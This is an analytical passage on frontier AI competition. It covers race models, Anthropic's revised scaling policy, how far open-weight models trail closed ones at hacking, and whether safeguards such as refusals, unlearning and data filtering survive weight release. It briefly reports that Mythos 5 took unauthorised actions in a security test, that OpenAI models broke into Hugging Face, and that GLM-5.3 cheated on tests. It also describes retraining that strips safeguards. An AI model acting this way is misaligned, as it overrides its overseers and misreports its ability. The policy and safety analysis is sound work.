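The ten developers in this example have fixed habits, but those in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) choose how careful to be in response to competition. In the paper's model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

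A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made disaster more likely, which costs ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

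*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. It rises with more teams and more enmity, and falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

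| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities increases the danger because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to hurry. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so its precautions increase in proportion to its lead. However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

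The race model explains how sensible people could end up taking risks that none of them would take alone. It is less useful for open models, because its race ends when one developer wins. Real developers keep building and publishing after someone else reaches a capability first, so the leader's caution cannot protect anyone from another developer's careless release a few months later. The ten-developer calculation is a better guide to that kind of misuse, and the race model to loss of control at the frontier.

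Later theorists have questioned the 2013 model's result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and do not race if it is high, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they cannot see each other's capabilities. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety once, so it cannot respond to what the others do. Firms that choose repeatedly can hold back on condition that their rivals do too, but only if they can see whether their rivals are holding back.

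*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption, made by advocates of racing, that rival states face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing increases the dangers to the racer too, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes the opponent more likely to race. If that is right, holding back can be in a country's own interest even without a guarantee that the other side will do the same.

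### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided a practical test of these theories. First published in September 2023, it defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

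Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned some more demanding measures, such as protecting weights from theft by hostile governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it described as public targets rather than firm commitments.

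Anthropic's main stated reason for easing its safety restrictions was a weakest-link argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

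In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition. Its tests had not shown clearly whether its models had crossed the thresholds. By then the models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the security measures might also be impossible for any company alone, since the research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would still face the uncertain test results and the difficulty of securing its models, so competition explains only part of the change.

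In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the revision, is franker about what keeping the promise would have required. He writes that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the matching security ready by then without something like a pause, possibly lasting years, and he did not think that would be a good idea for Anthropic. He also thought the old policy created bad incentives, because staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed would trigger requirements they could not meet. He writes that a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He had hoped the policies would push companies to improve their safeguards and give lawmakers something to build on.

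Many commenters on the post disagreed. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and another wrote that people had relied on it when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that anyone should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that his own earlier writing had generally discussed escape clauses.

Another commenter attacked the reasoning itself. "Cautious" describes how a developer behaves, so a company that moves as fast as it can to match a reckless one is no longer cautious, and it becomes less clear why the world should want it in front. Anthropic can answer that it still has better safeguards and does more safety research at any given speed. That may be true, but outsiders then need evidence of those differences, which the risk reports are meant to provide.

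Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. But they point out that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act, which a written report is unlikely to do. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic's own logic requires it to campaign harder for regulation.

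Anthropic still paused after dropping the promise. Nolan reports that it suspended training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July. In one of them, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a security test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. It also planned to wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it in research on making later models more capable. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it had also paused the general release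 of new advanced models.

These pauses count against the idea that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. Anthropic still had the highest-scoring model in Raschka's comparison in early December, months after its summer pause. But its closest rival had paused too, and the later delay is too recent for anyone to know its competitive effect. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also made these decisions itself and could reverse them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee interviewed by Nolan, welcomed the pauses but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

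### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's original promise had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace to a footnote. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate the risk.

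Other leading companies adopted similar conditions in 2025. OpenAI's April Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind's February framework said that its adoption of the listed measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework used the less direct test of whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, so a capability that a rival had already made available might count for less.

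Such clauses are reasonable for each company, because withholding a dangerous capability that is already freely available achieves little and loses customers. But if every company has one, a single careless release can lead companies across the industry to loosen their safeguards, including those that still prevent some harm. For example, few people might have the hardware to run the careless developer's open model, while anyone with a phone could get the same help from a closed service with weakened filters.

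Under its current policy, Anthropic instead starts with a lower level of commitment and promises to do more in certain circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate the work of large research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, delaying until it can. If one competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

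The promise about a lead resembles the leader's behaviour in the 2013 race model, where the leader becomes more cautious as its lead grows. The promise to match competitors resembles the behaviour of Hirshleifer's landowners, who build as high as their neighbours do. Neither promise helps much in the case the critics describe, where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so a rival's secrecy could prevent these promises from taking effect.

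### When restraint spreads

Because developers influence one another, one developer can improve the others' behavior as well as undermine it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in 2019 that customers, liability law and regulation all give companies reasons to develop AI responsibly, and that competition leads to poor safety mainly when these incentives are too weak. A company that shows a precaution is affordable can strengthen these incentives, because its rivals can no longer claim that nobody could take it and lawmakers have a working example.

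Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is an interested party, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that recruits may praise a practice partly to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much it matters.

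The policies themselves are better evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have now done so. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then built on these frameworks in rules that require leading developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's example doesn't explain all of this, but the history is hard to reconcile with the claim that one company's restraint never affects anyone else.

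Rivals have more readily copied measures that take little work or affect few customers, such as writing a framework or filtering a narrow category of questions, than more demanding ones. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its filters so hard to evade without pressure from its policy, but he also wrote in February that no law was close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. One commenter disagreed, citing the European code of practice, which allows developers to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. However, the developers themselves make that judgement, using much the same methods as in their voluntary policies.

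Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Anthropic needs to be at or near the frontier to influence other developers strongly, but its presence there encourages them to go faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension but believes the company's record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies a faster race. He also points out that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example from second place. If so, a developer could give up some of its lead without losing all its influence, and a modest pause would hurt it less than the race model implies.

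Imitation also depends on shared pressures. American companies recruit from the same pool of researchers, sell to many of the same customers and answer to the same legislators. Those pressures are weaker on a developer in Beijing that gives its weights away. Such a company may still take precautions, as Moonshot did when it cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro, but it is unclear whether Moonshot was following a competitor's example, responding to its government or protecting its reputation.

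## How soon frontier capabilities become openly available

The benefit to a company of holding back a dangerous capability depends on how soon someone else publishes a model that has it. Schneier put the American companies' lead at a few months. Several organisations have measured this gap, and most of their recent estimates for the best open models are between two and seven months. The estimates differ partly because the organisations use different tests and partly because they calculate the gap in different ways.

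### How to count the months

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open model reaching it. Researchers measure it by taking an open model's score on a test and counting the days from when a closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. Raschka found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days before Moonshot published that model's weights on 4 November 2026. Other well-known open models had longer lags: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

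By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown by 29 days to 93, because nobody had published a better open model in that time. The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears, and then it drops. If a new leading open model comes out every four months and is always two months behind at release, the lag climbs from two months to six before falling back to two, and averages four. Researchers could therefore report a lag of two, four or six months from the same facts, depending on whether they measure it at release, on average or just before the next release.

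Open models' distance behind closed models can be measured in months or in points. If a closed model suddenly improves, the gap in points widens that day, but the lag in months grows only if open models take longer than usual to match the improvement. This matters for 2026 because closed models became much better at hacking in April.

### The British tests of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed measurement of a dangerous capability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because each may have been the best open model at hacking when it came out.

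The first test had 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, breaking a weak code, or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. A technically minded person with little security experience could usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 required one to three years' experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

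At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test used simulated computer networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. In one, called The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and its final result was about the same as that of Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind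 the frontier on this test.

Overall, AISI estimates that leading open models trail by 4 to 7 months. In similar internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

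AISI lists several limits. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it had fewer networks, and it could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The study covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how far behind open models are in biology.

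The study also came too early to show how quickly open models would catch up with April's jump in hacking ability. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. June's open models matched closed models from before those gains, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether later open models would achieve similar gains.

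The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately, with different tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, and with GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of six months.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation published on 23 July, found that K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

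The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is told about a vulnerability and has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Exploits that give an attacker more power score higher. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the leading closed models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

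The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 at attacks with many stages, keeping track of what it had done across several systems and recovering from setbacks. GLM-5.2 had often completed the first stages but never a whole challenge. On Irregular's hardest set of problems, K3 made progress but had no confirmed success either.

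K3 was therefore well ahead of an open model only a month older, but still far behind the closed frontier. The official evaluation does not estimate the lag in months. It was preliminary, and its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error. The institutes also switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. Attackers would have to use the public versions, which block some requests, so the practical difference between K3 and a closed model was probably smaller for them than these scores suggest.

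The next strong open model came much closer to repeating the April jump. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it could build complete, sophisticated exploits without human help. At the end of September, five months after Anthropic announced that model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying a rival's unrestricted model as dangerous, but their assessment broadly agrees with an independent one by the research organisation Epoch AI.

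### Three estimates from Epoch AI

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it used this index to estimate that open models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the best closed models since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model when Meta released it in July 2024, and stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

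In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it identified the best open model available and the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This rule is lenient because an open model can score slightly lower and still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

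The gap in points also suggests that four months is a low estimate. Open models were eight points behind on average, and another Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier had advanced by about 14 points a year since reasoning models first appeared in September 2024. At that pace, eight points is nearly seven months of progress.

The third estimate covers only hacking. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. According to the scores in Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber version of the index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two April models, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points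 may mean little.

The lags of three months, four months, and six or seven months measure different things, so they don't show that the gap is widening. The first two are averages over a period and cover general ability. The third covers hacking and counts back from a single day in October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for some time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) already discussed that model on 21 August. If we count back from that date instead, the same scores give a lag of roughly four to five and a half months, close to what AISI found for GLM-5.2.

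| Estimate | Ability | Lag | How the months were counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Average since January 2023, lenient rule |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a strict rule | Average over each day from January to May |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | From one model's release to the other's |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months | From one model's release to the other's |
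| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months | From one model's release to the other's |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Back from October |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 2 months at release, 3 by December | Both ways, for K3.1 Pro |

### Models that do better on tests than at work

A model's scores on well-known public tests can rise more than its usefulness does, either because its developer deliberately trained it for those tests or because the questions got into its training data. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this claim with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a working program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than the older Opus 4.6.

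Results on public tests were very different. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent, the same as Opus 4.8 and only four points below GPT-5.5. These close scores need not come from training towards the test, because a test can no longer separate good models once they all score over 90 per cent. Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to measure the gap over several years with one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period when it was written.

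Epoch AI accepts that its estimate is probably too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Scores can also mislead when models cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which the model broke its instructions. A correct answer obtained by cheating counts towards a model's score unless someone checks how the model got it, although in a test of hacking the cheating may itself be evidence of what the model can do.

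Open models also seem to be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2's lag at hacking was four months on the narrow tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network. Epoch gave six models 11 pieces of its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those. The lag can also be large for reasons other than length. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

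### Models that nobody outside the company can use

Most of these estimates count the lag from when a closed model becomes available to customers. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that a company may have had the same capability privately for some time before that. The full interval between a capability first existing and becoming openly available is therefore longer than the published lag, by an amount outsiders can't measure.

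The relevant interval depends on who is preparing. A bank that wants to fix its software before attackers have a capable open model can start only once it has access to a capable closed one. Selected defenders received Mythos Preview in April. Everyone else had to wait, so their head start was shorter. A company that discovers a danger in an unreleased model can start warning people even earlier, if it chooses to.

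### Aisle and the software around a model

The tests may underestimate open models because AISI did not try to optimise the harness, the software around a model, for them. Improving the harness can often produce better results. Schneier's case that the lead is worth little depends heavily on the possibility of such improvements. His example is the company Aisle, which reproduced results of Mythos with a smaller model.

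How much that proves depends on what the smaller model was given. Anyone reproducing a published discovery already knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, which the original researchers did not. If researchers show a model the few hundred lines of code that contain a known flaw and it recognises the flaw, they have learned that it can judge code, but not that it would have picked those lines out of millions without also raising thousands of false alarms. A good harness might close some of that gap by working through the code piece by piece, but a fair comparison would have to start from the whole program and count false alarms as well as discoveries.

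According to Schneier, Aisle reproduced Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic's main worry was that Mythos could turn them into complete exploits. Open models were far behind closed ones at that second task. In the month Schneier's essay came out, K3 achieved full control in none of the 41 ExploitBench cases, while the leading closed models did so in about half. Aisle's result is a good reason to doubt that a company can keep the ability to find flaws to itself, but it doesn't show that a smaller model with better software equalled Mythos as a whole.

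By the autumn, an open model could build some real exploits too. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It used them to build working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Because the fixes showed where the flaws were, the test does not establish that GLM-5.3 could have found them unaided, though real attackers can also read published fixes.

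The Firefox test also shows why the lag alone is a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 was well behind the best closed models at the time but was still good enough for this job. If an attack needs only the ability that closed models had in April, their progress since then makes no difference to the victim.

### From a server to a gaming computer

Few people own the hardware to run K3, but smaller models can run on a single top-end gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 in August 2025. Epoch estimated that month that models of this kind trail frontier performance by 6 to 12 months, according to a copy of its findings on Longterm Wiki. Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

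This estimate is old for this field, and Epoch AI listed no newer one at the end of October 2026. In Mozilla's 2026 comparison, the best single-chip model scored far below the best open model of any size, which suggests that small models are still well behind, but the difference in scores can't be converted into months. A reasonable guess is that a well-funded group can run a model close to the frontier within a few months, while a person with a gaming computer has to wait until the following year.

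### Whether the gap is closing

The premise that some developers publish models close to the frontier has strong support. Two governments, a research organisation and an independent researcher have measured the lag with different tests and rules, and all found the best open models months rather than years behind. The April jump in hacking ability was a harder test of the premise because it was large and sudden. Open models were still far below that level in July, but by October GLM-5.3 was two points below GPT-5.5 and five below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. The support is weaker for long, open-ended work, and none of these studies measures a lag for the biological abilities that worry Amodei most.

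There is much less evidence about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. AISI is the only one of these groups that reports a clear narrowing on similar tests, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. But those ranges overlap, the newer one comes from only two models, and AISI has not published the older tests in detail. Epoch's estimate for general ability rose from three months to four, but that change is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate, and the method changed in between. Raschka's lags at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro in 2026. The evidence best fits a lag that has stayed at a few months since 2024, with large swings between releases, though it may have shortened for hacking.

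The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the time lag stays the same. In October 2026 the highest score on Epoch's general index was 169. The next month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At the average pace since late 2024, a gain of five points would have taken more than four months. If closed models keep improving faster than before, an open model that is four months behind will be further below the frontier than one that was four months behind in 2025, even as open and closed models both become more capable of doing harm.

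## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

An open model a few months behind the frontier would be less dangerous if its safeguards kept working after people downloaded it. Critics assume that users will remove them, and that a company's safety research therefore protects only the models the company runs itself. They are nearly right about the safeguards most developers rely on, which affect how a model answers. Safeguards that limit what a model learns last longer, though nobody has shown that they would stop a determined and well-funded attacker.

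### Why refusals come off so easily

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers then use far less data to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. This later training changes the model's behaviour but leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo the change with a little more training.

Researchers have tried to go further with "unlearning", which aims to make a finished model forget a subject. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that other researchers reversed unlearning by retraining on fewer than 100 examples. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, this takes minutes.

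Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one instead of removing the safeguards themselves. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), the MIT researcher Stephen Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had deliberately retrained to have no safeguards and openly labelled as such. The count doesn't measure how capable these models are or how many people use them.

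Researchers often measure a defence by how many steps of retraining it withstands. In each step, the software adjusts the weights after processing a small batch of examples. Casper put the limit for defences added after pretraining at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred" steps. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, several hundred, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). They add that a defence's inventors often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that outside testers defeat it much sooner. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

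Some open models have few effective safeguards to remove. TechInformed reports that when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is no hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first posted in August 2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology relevant to weapons, and used harmless related topics as a stand-in for it.

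Pretraining data contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little computing on each one. The researchers used a language model to draw up a blocklist of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the main stage of pretraining, the researchers dropped all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the total, even though many were harmless. For the final stage, which used higher-quality text, they tried two filters. The strong filter dropped every flagged document. The weak filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise risky biology, and kept the ones it scored as safe. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

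The filtered models scored no better than chance on one format of the biology test, but did as well as an unfiltered model in unrelated subjects.

To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the models on biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best defences added after training. Those added defences also failed quickly under retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. An honest business that adapts a model to its own work could therefore destroy an added safeguard without meaning to.

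Even so, 300 million tokens is only about one 1,800th of the text the models originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands, and Casper and colleagues estimate that the computing for such an attack might cost only tens of dollars. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the main obstacle is finding good material to retrain on. The harmless biology documents and test questions cost their makers more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. If so, filtering is a serious barrier to a novice but a much smaller one to a government laboratory with its own experts. The study did not test how much expertise an attacker would need.

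The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, had no training as assistants, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI tried filtering on its open model gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that the filter was ineffective. They suspect that results depend heavily on how a developer filters. Companies publish too little about their filters for outsiders to compare them.

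Filtering training data also works better on specialised knowledge than on general behaviour. Other researchers removed offensive text from training data, but their models did not reliably resist producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being offensive takes no precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory technique depends on facts that appear in only a small share of documents.

Later work supports the result for biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied filtering to models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at handling viral proteins but not others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper still calls robust safeguards for open models "an unsolved problem".

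In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model on filtered text and repeatedly adjusted it during training to make it worse at predicting medical text, which again served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text. When the model had a billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model. Medical papers are plentiful, so in this test the extra text would mainly add computing time. Needing that much more text would be a bigger problem for the attacker if dangerous text is scarce.

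### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering training data takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could train the missing material back in for legitimate users at reasonable cost, though doing so would be quite expensive for an attacker. The developer would then have to maintain several versions of the model.

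*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, describes a way to get those versions from a single training run. For each risky subject, the method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology, for example, the software updates the virology module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes entirely. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes it.

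A developer could publish the weights without the risky modules and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through its own service. In Anthropic's July statement on open models, Amodei named this research among the promising ways to make them safer.

The researchers began with a tiny model trained on children's stories, in which they could switch topics such as aliens on and off. They then trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and both held up strongly against malicious retraining. A model that unlearned the subject after training recovered almost all of its lost ability when retrained. With only half of the training data labelled, GRAM isolated risky knowledge better than filtering did, because unlabelled virology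 text still tended to change the virology module most. That could be an advantage, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

The method worked at every size up to 5 billion weights. Larger models lost more of the deleted subject relative to complete models of the same size, but they still retained more knowledge of it than smaller models did. The researchers have not worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions yet. Anthropic has not used the method in any model it sells and isn't sure it ever will.

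### Supplying the missing knowledge at the time of use

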